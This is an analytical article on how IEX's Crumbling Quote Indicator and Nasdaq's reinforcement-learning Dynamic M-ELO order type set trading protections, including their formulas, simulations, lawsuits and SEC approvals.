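A stock's price rarely changes on every exchange at once. For example, bids at $10.03 may disappear from one exchange, then another, until the best remaining bid is $10.02. IEX calls this a crumbling quote, and its Crumbling Quote Indicator is designed to detect the pattern before it is complete.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2018) sets out the version that IEX was then about to replace. It used the quotes of eight other exchanges. For a bid, it estimated the chance of an imminent fall as

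p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where

z = −1.2867 − 0.7030 N + 0.0143 F − 0.2170 NC + 0.1526 FC − 0.4771 EPos + 0.8703 ENeg + 0.1830 EPosPrev + 0.5122 ENegPrev + 0.4645 Delta.

N is the number of exchanges at the best bid and F the number at the best offer. NC is the drop in N from its highest point in the past millisecond, written as a negative number, and FC is the rise in F from its lowest point in the same period. If the best bid or offer has changed within that millisecond, the period starts at that change. EPos is 1 if the latest update was an exchange joining the best bid, ENeg is 1 if it was an exchange leaving, and each is otherwise 0. EPosPrev and ENegPrev are defined the same way for the previous update. Delta is how many of Nasdaq, EDGX and BZX have just left the best bid.

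This is a logistic regression, a standard way of turning a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. If p exceeded a threshold, the signal came on for that price and stayed on for two milliseconds. The threshold was 0.39 when the gap between bid and offer was a cent or less, 0.45 for gaps up to two cents, 0.51 up to three cents and 0.39 beyond that. At 0.39, the signal could come on even when the estimated probability of a fall was below 0.5, so IEX accepted some false alarms to miss fewer falls.

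### One order in a falling market

Suppose a share's best bid is $10.03 and its best offer is $10.04, and six of the eight exchanges are quoting each price. A pension fund is bidding $10.03 for 1,000 shares on IEX with a *D-Limit* (discretionary limit) order, a fixed-price order that IEX moves when the signal comes on. (IEX introduced D-Limit after revising the numbers above, so the example combines an older formula with a newer order type.) Within a third of a millisecond, three exchanges lower their bids.

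| Microseconds | Event | Exchanges still at $10.03 | Estimated chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market steady | 6 | 0.4% |
| 100 | Nasdaq's bid drops | 5 | 4% |
| 200 | EDGX's bid drops | 4 | 22% |
| 300 | BZX's bid drops | 3 | 53% |

In the last row, z = −1.2867 − 2.1090 + 0.0858 + 0.6510 + 0.8703 + 0.5122 + 1.3935 = 0.117, which gives p = 0.53. That exceeds 0.39, so IEX lowers the fund's bid to $10.02.

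A fast trader sees the second bid drop and, at 200 microseconds, sends IEX an order to sell 1,000 shares at $10.03. The order leaves the coil at 550 microseconds, when IEX has no bid at that price. The bids on the remaining three exchanges then drop to $10.02. Without the signal, the fund would have paid $10 more in total for the 1,000 shares than at the new best bid.

A *discretionary peg* order, by contrast, is hidden and follows the market. In the version IEX described in 2022, a buy order rests a cent below the best bid, at $10.02 in this example, but will pay up to the midpoint of $10.035 if a seller arrives. While the signal is on, the order stays at $10.02.

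If the three other exchanges had kept their bids at $10.03, the signal would have been a false alarm. The fund would have missed any seller who arrived at $10.03 during those two milliseconds, and might have had to pay more later.

### Ten years of revisions

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017) describes the change that produced the formula above. The earlier formula had six variables, a single threshold of 0.6 and three preconditions, including one that the best bid and offer had not changed in the past millisecond. IEX dropped the preconditions and replaced four variables with seven new ones. According to WatersTechnology's *IEX Doubles Predictive Power of IEX Signal*, the share of price changes that the signal predicted rose from 9% to about 26%, or 44% with more weight on heavily traded shares. The 2018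 revision adjusted the numbers and let a new signal replace one that was still active.

IEX then proposed replacing the single formula with nine rules, any of which could turn on the signal, using prices and order sizes from eleven exchanges (SEC, 2022, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change*). One rule, for example, turns on the signal when at least two of Nasdaq, EDGX and BZX have left the best bid within the past millisecond. On data from March 2022, the old formula predicted 43% of the price moves that would hurt a resting order, weighted by volume, and the nine rules would have predicted 62%. Almost the same share of signals correctly predicted the direction of the next price change, 78% for the old formula and 79% for the new rules. *IEX Increases Crumbling Quote Protection in Displayed Trading* (Basar, 2023) reported that IEX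 introduced the rules for hidden orders in April 2023 and made them the default for D-Limit that November.

Each of the nine rules also has a running score for each share, which starts the day at 0.50. Whenever the rule's condition occurs, IEX multiplies the score by 0.94, then adds 0.06 if the price falls within two milliseconds. Rules about disappearing bids count only while their score is above 0.30. Nine false alarms in a row reduce the score from 0.50 to 0.29 and switch the rule off. One correct prediction after that raises it to 0.33 and switches the rule back on. Which of these rules are in force therefore depends on recent market activity, even though the arithmetic is fixed.

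In explaining these revisions to the SEC, IEX said that it had tested alternatives on past market data and found more accurate ones. For the 2023 version, it also cited new exchanges and higher volatility, volumes and retail trading (Basar, 2023, *IEX Improves Protection Against Adverse Price Moves*). These market changes would probably have happened without IEX. IEX did not give traders' adaptation to the signal as a reason.

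Fitting the formula to a log of past trading was safer for IEX than for the exchange in the surcharge example. The formula predicts quotes on other exchanges, and IEX has only about 3% of the market, so its rules give traders little reason to quote differently elsewhere. Treating their behaviour as fixed is therefore a fair approximation. PolicyRisk's *IEX Fine-Tunes Math Rule for Smoother Stock Quote Handling* (2026) reports that in May 2026 IEX added its own quote to the prices the signal uses. This made the approximation slightly less accurate, because if IEX alone has the best bid and the signal lowers it, the signal could in principle react to a fall that it caused.

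IEX estimated that the 2026 change would raise coverage from 70.1% to 75.0% and accuracy from 67% to 68%. The 67% is well below the 79% accuracy in the 2022 tests. Accuracy might have fallen because traders learned to avoid the signal, but a change in the market or in how IEX measures accuracy might also explain the lower figure. The published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

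IEX did respond to traders' behaviour in other ways. From January 2018 it charged traders 0.3 cents for each share they took while the signal was on, above a monthly threshold of a million shares or 5% of the trader's volume on IEX, whichever was larger. It said the fee was meant to discourage strategies that targeted resting orders at those moments. IEX did the calculation separately for each identifier under which a firm traded, which in principle allowed the same trick as the surcharge. A firm that traded 20 million shares in a month, 1.5 million of them taken while the signal was on, would owe $1,500, but it would owe nothing if it split its trading equally between two identifiers. IEX's filings show no sign that anyone did this.

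### Citadel's case against D-Limit

Until 2020, the signal affected only hidden orders. In December 2019 the SEC published IEX's proposal for D-Limit, which would extend the signal to visible orders. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, objected. When the SEC approved D-Limit in 2020, Citadel challenged the approval in the federal appeals court in Washington.

IEX's main evidence was that the signal was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.6 seconds for each stock, yet 24% of the trading against its displayed orders occurred then. The SEC inferred that fast traders were targeting those moments. Citadel replied that the figures showed only bursts of trading. A large investor who sells on every exchange at once pushes the price down, so heavy trading and falling prices coincide even if nobody is exploiting a delay. Citadel also said that the signal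 would catch orders it sent on behalf of retail investors.

In July 2022 the court rejected the challenge. Judge Justin Walker wrote that trading so heavily in two-millisecond windows required "either incredible chance or incredible technological advantages". Citadel fills retail customers' orders by selling them shares from its own account. It buys on exchanges for itself, so it controls the timing of those purchases.

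Citadel's point about large sellers deserves more weight than the remark about chance suggests, because a seller who trades on every exchange at once can set off the signal without meaning to. The SEC had a better answer. It said these sellers can, and generally do, send their IEX orders a fraction of a millisecond early, so that all their orders arrive together and the signal doesn't catch the one at IEX. The sellers are adapting to the rule, and the SEC counted this in the rule's favour. But it also limits what D-Limit can do. A fund whose bid meets such a well-timed sale still buys just before the price falls, because no formula based on other exchanges' quotes can predict the fall before those quotes move.

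Citadel also argued that D-Limit quotes were not "immediate" and so did not qualify for protection under the trade-through rule. The court accepted the SEC's view that the quotes were immediate because every step happens automatically. Courts give the SEC great deference on technical questions, and the judges asked only whether its decision was reasonable and supported by enough evidence, not whether D-Limit was good policy.

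The signal has become less rare since then. IEX expected it to be on for 0.4% of the day, about 94 seconds, after the May 2026 change. That figure gives more weight to heavily traded shares, which explains part of the increase. IEX's other figures for early 2020 ranged from 0.026% of the day in January to 0.125% in March, although in March a slightly smaller share of trading took place while the signal was on. Still, the signal has to be on more often to predict more price moves, and the SEC had approved D-Limit partly because it would affect so little of the day.

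### The delay that Cboe could not have

Cboe had proposed a different approach for its EDGA exchange in 2019. Orders seeking to trade immediately would have been delayed by up to four milliseconds, more than eleven times as long as IEX's delay. Traders with resting orders could have cancelled or repriced them without delay while the incoming orders waited. Supporters said this would reduce the advantage of firms with the fastest connections, according to CFO's *Cboe Speed Bump Runs Into SEC Road Block* (2020).

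The SEC rejected Cboe's plan for a delay on EDGA in February 2020. When it approved IEX's D-Limit later that year, it explained that IEX had produced evidence of latency arbitrage on its exchange, while Cboe had produced none for EDGA. It also explained that IEX's delay applied to both sides of a trade, while EDGA's would have treated them differently throughout the day.

EDGA would also have let the traders who gained from repricing decide when to do it. They could have used the four milliseconds to back out of any trade for any reason. IEX's formula can be wrong, but it moves an order only under published conditions, and the order's owner can't add to them.

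### Options and the second lawsuit

In January 2025 IEX applied to open an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. The case for protecting dealers' quotes is in some ways stronger for options than for shares. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options on some 11,000 shares and similar securities, and when one share's price moves, a dealer may have to update hundreds or thousands of option prices. Professional dealers known as *market makers* supply more than 99% of the orders and quotes waiting on options exchanges. Under its plan, IEX would cancel or reprice the quotes of market makers who opted in whenever a formula predicted that prices were about to move against them.

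The SEC approved the exchange on September 18, 2025. Citadel, which handles about 30% of US trading in options on shares, sued again. Citadel said that IEX had no trading data showing that latency arbitrage was a problem in options. It also called the protection one-sided, because IEX would reprice a quote that was about to lose money but leave one that was about to make an unusually large profit.

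On May 29, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit ruled against Citadel on every point. The court reasoned that IEX could not have had trading data from an exchange that did not yet exist. Five market makers had told the SEC that latency arbitrage was costly. One said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce the problem, and another, Volant Trading, had left the business. The court accepted the one-sidedness because only market makers have to keep quoting prices all day, and they should offer other investors better quotes if quoting is safer. That improvement is a prediction, since the exchange had not opened when the court ruled.

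The weakest part of the SEC's case was its measure of harm to ordinary investors. IEX estimated that the protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, although the figure reached 0.2% for some options. Citadel asked what share of orders it would affect, since investors may also trade most when prices are moving. The court replied that this number would be misleading, because a tool that targets arbitrage well will affect many orders, most of them from arbitrageurs. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but it means that a high share counts as good targeting and a low share as little harm, so neither could be evidence against the plan. Knowing who sent the affected orders would settle the matter. Regulators have a database that might show this, with more than 400 billion new records a day, but the court held that the SEC did not have to analyse it within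 its 90-day deadline.

### Publishing the formula

The SEC defended IEX Options partly on the grounds that the rules were "predetermined, transparent, and codified". IEX made a similar point in 2022, when it told the SEC that anyone could perform the calculations in its nine rules. A trader who suspects that IEX moved an order wrongly can therefore check the calculation. Rivals can also copy the formula. NYSE American, another exchange, adopted an early version for one of its order types and dropped it in 2024, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2025). Nasdaq's trained delay is much harder for an outsider to reproduce because it uses 142 kinds of data and changes with weekly retraining.

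The same openness helps a trader who wants to act before the signal turns on, and the best time to do so is when the estimate is just below the threshold. In the pension fund example, the estimate stood at 22% after two exchanges had dropped their bids, and the trader could calculate that one more dropped bid would turn on the signal. An order sent then failed because BZX dropped its bid only 100 microseconds later. If BZX had taken 400 microseconds, the order would have come out of the coil first and the trader would have sold at $10.03.

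Keeping the formula secret would not prevent this, because a trader needs only a good price forecast and can build one from the same public quotes. The formula also would not stay secret for long. A firm could work it out by sending small orders and noting which ones failed to trade. From November 2017, IEX made this easier by telling traders which of their trades had taken place while the signal was on. It did this to prepare them for the new fee, according to its *New FIX Tag Values and Launch of the Crumbling Quote Remove Fee* (2017).

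Publishing the formula is more dangerous if traders can change its inputs. A trader who is the only bidder at $10.03 on BZX could withdraw that bid just after the bids at that price on Nasdaq and EDGX had disappeared. This would turn on the signal and push every D-Limit bid on IEX down to $10.02, leaving the trader's own ordinary bid on IEX ahead of them. Or the trader could create nine consecutive false alarms to switch off one of the newer rules. Both tactics would require placing bids on the right exchanges at the right microsecond and risking real money if someone accepted them, and both could count as spoofing. IEX has not cited either tactic as a reason for revising the formula.

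In June 2025 IEX proposed a second published signal, the Quote Imbalance Indicator, which compares the number of shares on offer with the number that buyers want. It would be on for about two and a half hours a day. Hidden orders that used it would trade less often, but IEX's tests showed better *mark-outs*, a measure of how far the midpoint moves after a trade. For discretionary pegs, the improvement after one second was 7.9% of the gap between bid and offer. Each trader could choose which of the two signals to use.

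## How Nasdaq trained a system to set a trading delay

IEX's formula predicts price moves, but people decided what an order should do when the signal comes on. Nasdaq automated more of the rule in Dynamic M-ELO, where a neural network sets how long the orders in each stock must wait before they can trade. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence & Reinforcement Learning Methods Towards Improving Execution Outcomes*, five researchers at the exchange (Kafkes, Puig Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) described how they built the system before anyone had traded under it.

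### An order for patient investors

M-ELO is short for Midpoint Extended Life Order. It is a hidden order that trades at the midpoint, and Nasdaq introduced it in 2018 for pension funds and other investors who care more about price than speed. Its main protection is the *holding period*, a compulsory wait before it can trade with another M-ELO. (A second version, added in 2019, can also trade with some ordinary midpoint orders.)

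Suppose a pension fund's M-ELO bid has completed its holding period and the midpoint is $10.02. A fast trader learns that the midpoint is about to fall to $10.01 and sends a M-ELO to sell. If her order had no holding period, she would sell to the fund at $10.02. With a holding period of 10 milliseconds, the midpoint falls before her order can trade, and she gets only $10.01. But the holding period also delays sellers who don't know the price is about to fall, and some of them cancel and go elsewhere before it ends.

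The holding period starts only when the midpoint is acceptable to the order's owner. A buyer who will pay at most $10.01 waits for the midpoint to fall to $10.01, and then waits out the holding period.

According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), Nasdaq first set the holding period at 500 milliseconds. It cut this to 10 in 2020, after traders said that half a second made them miss trades in stocks that usually traded faster. To check that the cut was safe, Nasdaq took its past M-ELO trades and looked up the midpoint at which each would have happened after a shorter wait. Average mark-outs would have changed by only 0.10 basis points, or a tenth of a cent on a $100 trade. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.)

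That calculation treated traders' behaviour as fixed, but they seem to have responded strongly to the shorter wait. Markets Media's *Nasdaq’s M-ELO Order Enhancement Shows Early Returns* (2020) reported that daily M-ELO volume rose from about 8 million shares to more than 15 million within two weeks. It also reported a 20% rise on the previous month in "reloads", where a firm sends another order on the same side of the same stock within five seconds of a trade. Markets were unusual in the spring of 2020, so the shorter wait may not fully explain these increases. Still, Nasdaq had good reason to think that the length of the wait affects how many orders arrive.

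### Ten possible waits

Some users found even 10 milliseconds too long at times. The new system chooses among ten waits, from 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds in steps of 0.25. Each stock starts the day at 1.25 milliseconds. Every 30 seconds, or 780 times a day, the network can leave the wait unchanged or adjust it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds in either direction. The longest wait is a quarter of the old one, and the shortest is less than the 0.35 milliseconds that IEX's coil imposes.

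Kafkes and colleagues thought the ideal system would reconsider the delay with every new order. But they judged that such a system would be hard to train and too slow to run, and that updates every 15 to 30 seconds gave the best balance.

A change also applies to orders that are already waiting. If an order has waited 1 millisecond of a required 2 when the network cuts the wait to 1.5, it has half a millisecond left. Without this rule, an order that arrived just before a cut could become eligible later than one that arrived just after the cut.

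The network can lengthen the wait by at most half a millisecond every 30 seconds, which is too slow for a sudden shock, so the researchers wrote a separate rule by hand. Whenever the best bid or offer changes, the system measures the gap between the highest and lowest midpoints of the past three seconds. If the gap exceeds the stock's threshold, the wait rises to 12 milliseconds for the next 750 milliseconds, and this period restarts if the price remains unstable. In an example Nasdaq gave the SEC, the threshold is 3 cents and the midpoint has ranged from $10.00 to $10.05, so the longer wait applies.

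The threshold is the gap that would have labelled 1% of the previous trading day, or about four minutes, as unstable. A program finds it by repeatedly testing a gap in the middle of a range and discarding the half that can't contain the answer. Because the threshold is based on the previous day, the system may treat far more than 1% of a turbulent day as unstable if it follows a calm one. The day after a turbulent one, a stock has to move further to get the same protection.

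### What the network learns

The network has more than 35,000 adjustable parameters. It takes in 142 numbers about the market and puts out five, one for each permitted change to the wait. Each output is a *Q-value*, an estimate of the total reward if the system makes that change now and the best available changes afterwards. Later rewards count for less in this total. The system makes the change with the highest Q-value.

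At first the choices are random and the estimates are worthless. After each choice the simulator returns a reward R and a new state of the market, s′. In the standard version of the method, training then moves the estimate for the choice just made towards

R + γ Q′(s′, a*).

Here a* is the action the network values most in the new state, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and Q′ is the value from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. The method is called a *double deep Q-network* because it uses this second copy. The highest of five noisy estimates is usually too high, and using one network to pick the action and another to value it reduces this error. The slower copy also keeps training stable, which is the benefit Kafkes and colleagues stress.

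Nasdaq changed the usual training method in two ways that affect which data the network learns from. The network learns only from half-minutes with some trading or price movement to score, which leaves out many quiet periods in thinly traded stocks. Nasdaq also stored the training examples for fill rates and mark-outs separately, so that neither would crowd out the other.

Of the 142 inputs, 70 describe the sizes of recent M-ELO trades, over periods from 30 seconds to half an hour. Others cover price swings, the gap between bid and offer, the number of firms sending orders and the current wait. To see what the network had learned, the researchers changed one input at a time. Raising 27 of the inputs tended to lengthen the wait, and raising another 25 tended to shorten it. The other 90 had no clear direction.

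Some of these effects make sense. The network lengthens the wait when prices are volatile and shortens it when typical trades are large, which the researchers associate with calm periods. Others are harder to explain. The wait tends to lengthen when more firms send M-ELOs to sell and shorten when more firms send M-ELOs to buy. Resting orders show the same pattern. M-ELO treats buyers and sellers alike, so its design doesn't explain the difference. The orders in the training data date from early 2022, when US share prices fell, and the network may have learned to associate selling with trouble. That association could fail in a rising market. Traders can also change some of these inputs, for example by adding resting bids.

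### The objective as printed

The system's objective has two parts. For a given period, the fill rate is

FR = shares traded / total incoming shares.

For a trade at time t, the mark-out in basis points is

MO = 10,000 × |M(t) − M(t+δ)| / M(t+δ),

where M is the midpoint and δ is one second in the published results. If the midpoint rises from $10.02 to $10.03 in the second after a trade, the mark-out is 9.97. If it falls to $10.01, the mark-out is 9.99. The buyer is pleased in the first case and the seller in the second, but the formula treats both moves as equally bad.

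Mark-out uses the absolute value of the price move because the buyer's gain equals the seller's loss, so adding the two would give zero for every trade. But the absolute value makes mark-out a loose proxy for protection, because it measures how far the price moved and not who lost. A cent that a pension fund loses to a fast trader counts the same as a cent it loses to another pension fund.

Fill rate is also a proxy, and traders control its denominator, the number of shares they send. Suppose a trader used to send 1,000 shares and trade 300, but responds to shorter waits by sending 3,000 and trading 600. She now trades twice as much through M-ELO, but her fill rate has dropped from 30% to 20%.

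The reward for each half-minute compares the network's results with those of a fixed 10-millisecond wait. In slightly tidied notation, it is

R = λ × Σ qᵢ(MOᵢ,net − MOᵢ,10) / Σ qᵢ + (1 − λ) × (FR_net − FR_10),

where qᵢ is the number of shares in trade i, "net" stands for the network's wait and "10" for the fixed one. The fill-rate part compares two simulations of the same half-minute. The mark-out part takes each trade that happened under the network's wait and asks what its mark-out would have been if it had happened later, at the end of a 10-millisecond wait.

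In this second comparison, a wait of 1 millisecond makes the trade happen 9 milliseconds earlier than it would have. If the one-second window moves with the trade, the two windows share 991 of their 1,000 milliseconds. The mark-outs can then differ only for trades where the midpoint moved in the first 9 milliseconds of the earlier window or the last 9 of the later one.

The sign of the reward can also conflict with the system's stated goal. Kafkes and colleagues write that "the goal is to minimize price deviation in any direction". But suppose a trade has a mark-out of 3 basis points under the network's wait and would have had 2 under the fixed one. The formula gives 3 − 2 = +1, so the reward goes up because the price moved more.

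This looks like a notation error, and the white paper seems to combine equations for two versions of the mark-out. The buyer's version of the mark-out formula has a minus sign inside the absolute value, where it has no effect. The minus sign would matter in a signed mark-out, which is positive when the price moves in a trader's favour. Higher is better for a signed mark-out, so the formula for reporting improvements would be correct to subtract the baseline from the network's result, as it does. The researchers also say they adapted that formula for quantities "which can vary between positive and negative values", whereas an absolute value is never negative.

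The reported fall in mark-outs doesn't prove that the code was right, because the formula behind it has the same problem. Better evidence is that the network lengthens the wait in volatile markets, as one would expect if large price moves reduced its reward and longer waits helped to avoid them. Only Nasdaq's code could confirm this, but the natural correction is to swap the two mark-outs, so that a smaller price move earns a higher reward.

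### Choosing λ

The weight λ sets the balance between the two goals, from 0, where only fill rates count, to 1, where only mark-outs count. The white paper calls it a "weighting design factor" but does not give its value. Nasdaq told the SEC that it had built versions of the model that favoured mark-outs, fill rates or a blend.

A value of λ that seems reasonable can have odd effects because fill rates and mark-outs use different units. If the program enters fill rates as fractions, then at λ = 0.5 a mark-out improvement of 0.1 basis points counts as much as a fill rate increase of ten percentage points.

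Take two made-up policies, with the sign corrected. Compared with the fixed wait, the *fast* policy raises the fill rate by 5 percentage points and makes mark-outs 0.04 basis points worse. The *careful* policy raises the fill rate by 1 point and makes mark-outs 0.02 basis points better. Their rewards are

fast: 0.05(1 − λ) − 0.04λ = 0.05 − 0.09λ

careful: 0.01(1 − λ) + 0.02λ = 0.01 + 0.01λ.

The fast and careful policies are equal at λ = 0.4. Training favours the fast policy below that value and the careful policy above it. The market data can't determine which policy is right, because that depends on how much investors would pay to avoid a missed trade.

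### A market that replays old orders

An untrained network could do serious damage on a live exchange, so the researchers built an artificial market. It replays the orders that traders sent in the first quarter of 2022 and matches them under M-ELO's rules, using the wait the network has chosen. The researchers used 380 of the 6,257 stocks that traded through M-ELO. Those 380 made up 67% of its volume and gave the network about 296,000 decisions per simulated day.

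Cancellations need special treatment. Suppose a fund's order traded after its 10-millisecond wait on the real day. In the simulation, a shorter wait lets its partner trade with someone else first, and the fund's order stays on the exchange. The log can't show how long the fund would have left it there. The simulator therefore looks up how often this user cancels orders in this stock at this time of day. It draws at random whether the user cancels and, if so, draws the delay from an exponential distribution fitted to the user's past delays. The chance of a cancellation within τ seconds is

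p(1 − e^(−τ/m)),

where p is the user's usual cancellation rate and m is the average delay. For a user who cancels 60% of her orders after an average of four seconds, the chance of a cancellation within one second is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or about 13%.

Kafkes and colleagues recognise that a different wait would change how people cancel. But p and m come from a market with a 10-millisecond wait, and both stay the same when the network chooses a different wait. The simulator can calculate which orders would still be there to cancel, but not whether their owners would become more or less patient.

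The simulation also takes the arrival of orders as given. Traders don't send more or larger orders when M-ELO becomes faster, although actual volume nearly doubled after the delay was cut in 2020. A broker whose order trades early doesn't send another in response. If a broker cancelled an order after 5 milliseconds on the real day and tried again ten seconds later, the first order may trade in the simulation, and the second still arrives even though the broker no longer needs the shares.

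The most serious omission is the fast traders the wait is meant to protect against. If the 10-millisecond wait worked, it kept many of them away, so the log contains few of their orders. The simulator then tests a wait of 0.25 milliseconds on the patient traders who remained. Short waits may look safe in this test because the long wait had already kept away many of the traders who would exploit them. Nobody in the simulation discovers that waits have become shorter, learns when they are shortest or comes back to take advantage. Fast traders might not return in practice, but the simulation could not have shown it if they did.

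The researchers checked the simulator by running it with a 10-millisecond delay and comparing its trades with the real ones. It produced slightly too few trades but otherwise matched well. They describe the fit as "high RMSE values", averaging above 0.95. However, root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far predictions are from the truth, so a high value would mean a poor fit. They probably meant a measure such as R², for which 1 is a perfect fit.

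A good match at 10 milliseconds shows that the simulator can reproduce past trading under the rule in force at the time. The white paper doesn't report a harder test that Nasdaq's history made possible. The researchers could have replayed orders from early 2020, when the wait was 500 milliseconds, with the simulator set to 10, and compared the result with what happened after the cut. That would have shown how much of the rise in volume came from existing orders being matched more easily, and how much came from traders sending new orders, which the simulator would have missed.

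### Weekly retraining

Kafkes and colleagues expected the market to drift away from the training data. They trained the whole network on data up to January 20, 2022, then froze its early layers and let the later ones adjust to the newest data, daily in one version and weekly in another. They reasoned that a trading day usually resembles the previous week more than it resembles earlier months. They also recommended retraining the whole network every one to three months.

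Nasdaq chose to retrain the network weekly in live use. It told the SEC that it would discard a retrained network that did worse than the existing one on mark-outs and fill rates. Retraining can change how much weight the network gives to each input, but not the list of inputs, the two goals or the range of waits.

In the published tests, the network for each day had trained only on earlier days, which guards against it memorising the answers. But the tests begin on January 1, while the first stage of training runs to January 20, so in those early weeks the network had either trained on very little data or was tested on days it had already trained on.

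Live retraining differs from these tests because new logs contain people's reactions to last week's waits. If fast traders return and mark-outs get worse, the network can learn to lengthen the wait, though only to 2.5 milliseconds in normal conditions. As in the surcharge example, retraining still can't anticipate the next reaction. The comparison with a 10-millisecond wait also becomes more speculative after the launch. In 2022 that wait was the rule, so the log showed how people behaved under it. Now the simulator has to estimate how orders sent under short waits would have fared under a long one.

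### The simulated gains

Against the fixed 10-millisecond wait, Dynamic M-ELO raised the simulated fill rate by 20.3% and reduced mark-outs by 11.4%. The first figure is a relative change, so a fill rate of 25% would become about 30%. The researchers add the two figures to get a combined improvement of 31.7% (one passage has 31.1%, apparently a misprint). These averages give more weight to heavily traded stocks. The results for individual stocks varied a great deal:

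| | Mark-out improvement | Fill-rate improvement | Combined improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 11.4% | 20.3% | 31.7% |
| 75th percentile | 19.6% | 18.0% | 38.6% |
| Median | 3.8% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| 25th percentile | −1.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |

Each column ranks the stocks separately, so the last three rows don't add up across columns. The median stock gained far less than the headline figure, especially in mark-outs, which got worse for at least a quarter of the stocks. The average gain in fill rate is higher than the gain at the 75th percentile, so much of that average comes from a minority of stocks with large gains or heavy trading.

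Some of the extra trades came from orders that traders had cancelled within 10 milliseconds on the real day, so they could never have traded under the old rule. Kafkes and colleagues explain that brokers' programs often move orders between exchanges for large investors, so a quick cancellation need not come from a high-speed trader. But the fill rate would rise just as much if the cancelled orders did come from high-speed traders.

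The network changed the wait about 140 times a day in the average stock, or 18% of the times it could have. To test whether the network was useful, the researchers compared it with several fixed waits and with a wait that switched at random among the permitted values. They concluded that the network reached combinations of fill rate and mark-out that no fixed wait could match.

That conclusion concerns two separate measures. Adding them into one figure requires deciding how much each is worth, just as setting λ does. In the sum, a 1% improvement in fill rate counts as much as a 1% improvement in mark-out, whatever their starting values.

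Return to the fast and careful policies, and suppose the average mark-out under the fixed wait is 0.36 basis points. By the researchers' formula, which divides each change in mark-out by the larger of the two values, the fast policy makes mark-outs 10% worse and the careful one makes them 5.6% better. The ranking then depends on the fill rate before the change:

| Fill rate under the fixed wait | Fast policy | Careful policy |
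|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% − 10% = 10% | 4% + 5.6% = 9.6% |
| 50% | 10% − 10% = 0% | 2% + 5.6% = 7.6% |

Each policy has the same effect in both rows, with the same number of extra shares traded per hundred and the same change in mark-outs, yet the fast policy ranks higher only in the first row. A total in dollars would avoid this, but it would require estimating the cost of a missed trade, which is very different for a fund that can try again tomorrow and one that has to sell today.

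The comparison with fixed waits shows that Nasdaq wanted something other than the highest sum. The network beat every fixed wait in the comparison on combined improvement except the shortest, 0.25 milliseconds, which filled more orders but had worse mark-outs. Anyone who wanted to maximise the combined figure would have set every wait to 0.25 milliseconds. Choosing the network makes sense only for someone who gives mark-outs more weight than they have in the 31.7% figure.

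## Nasdaq's trained delay before the regulator and in live trading

Nasdaq filed for Dynamic M-ELO on December 21, 2022. Two people wrote to the SEC to object: Joseph Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading, and R. T. Leuchtkafer, who gave no affiliation. Nasdaq amended the filing twice, and the SEC approved it on September 7, 2023. The order type went live in stages in April and May 2024. *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* (Basar, 2024) reports that it was the first AI-powered order type the SEC approved.

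### What Nasdaq had to explain

In its first filing, Nasdaq named only some of the network's 142 inputs. Themis wanted the full list so that traders could judge how the system worked, and questioned whether M-ELO needed anything so complicated. Leuchtkafer warned that approval would set "a dangerously vague standard" for describing complex order types. Both contrasted Nasdaq's partial disclosure with IEX's published formula.

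Nasdaq published the list in March 2023. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2023) records that Nasdaq also described the weekly retraining and promised regular performance figures. Leuchtkafer replied that the list was confusing and used unexplained terms such as "synthetic mark-out". Nasdaq then expanded its definitions. It had also attached its researchers' white paper, but Leuchtkafer thought few traders could follow it and that the filing itself should explain the system in plain English.

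The SEC conceded much of this. It wrote that the model's "complete details are, for most intents and purposes, not readily intelligible", and that even Nasdaq would find it immensely difficult to predict the exact wait for a given stock at a given moment. It approved the order type anyway because the rule fixes the range of waits and limits how often and how far they can change.

That is enough for a pension fund to decide whether it can accept the delay. Traders can't check that Nasdaq applied the rule correctly, because they would need the network's parameters and Nasdaq's private data on M-ELO orders. Nasdaq keeps a copy of every version of the network and will give it to the SEC on request, so the SEC can do the check.

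Nasdaq must file a proposal before it changes the inputs, the range of waits or the timetable for adjusting them. It can change the weight of each input every week without filing, because the SEC decided that the approved rule already implies those changes. Nasdaq promised to alert traders before it deploys a retrained network that it expects to change fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. Smaller changes could add up without an alert: if mark-outs got 9% worse at each of four weekly retrainings, they would end up 41% worse. Nasdaq discards a retrained network that performs worse overall, but mark-outs could still drift this way if gains in fill rates could offset the losses.

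### The dispute over discretion

US law separates exchanges from brokers partly by how much freedom they have over a customer's order. A broker may use judgement about when and how to trade it, but an exchange has to use "established, non-discretionary methods" under the SEC's Rule 3b-16.

Leuchtkafer argued that Dynamic M-ELO fails this test. The same order in the same market conditions could wait for one length of time in May and another in August, because Nasdaq had retrained the network in between. Nasdaq also chooses the network's data, goals and possible actions. Leuchtkafer thought this gave Nasdaq the kind of control over a customer's order that a broker has. The SEC had accepted IEX's order types as non-discretionary because IEX had written their conditions into its rulebook, so any trader could reproduce the calculation.

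Nasdaq answered that its system follows a mathematical procedure and cannot deviate from it. It said that a change in the weights is not a decision like a person's decision about how to handle an order. Nasdaq also pointed out that it already used randomised timers to settle some races between orders, and that nobody had suggested this made it a broker.

The SEC agreed with Nasdaq. Every step that determines the wait is in place before the trading day begins, and the network stays the same until the next retraining. The SEC added that Nasdaq's rulebook did not have to be as detailed as IEX's.

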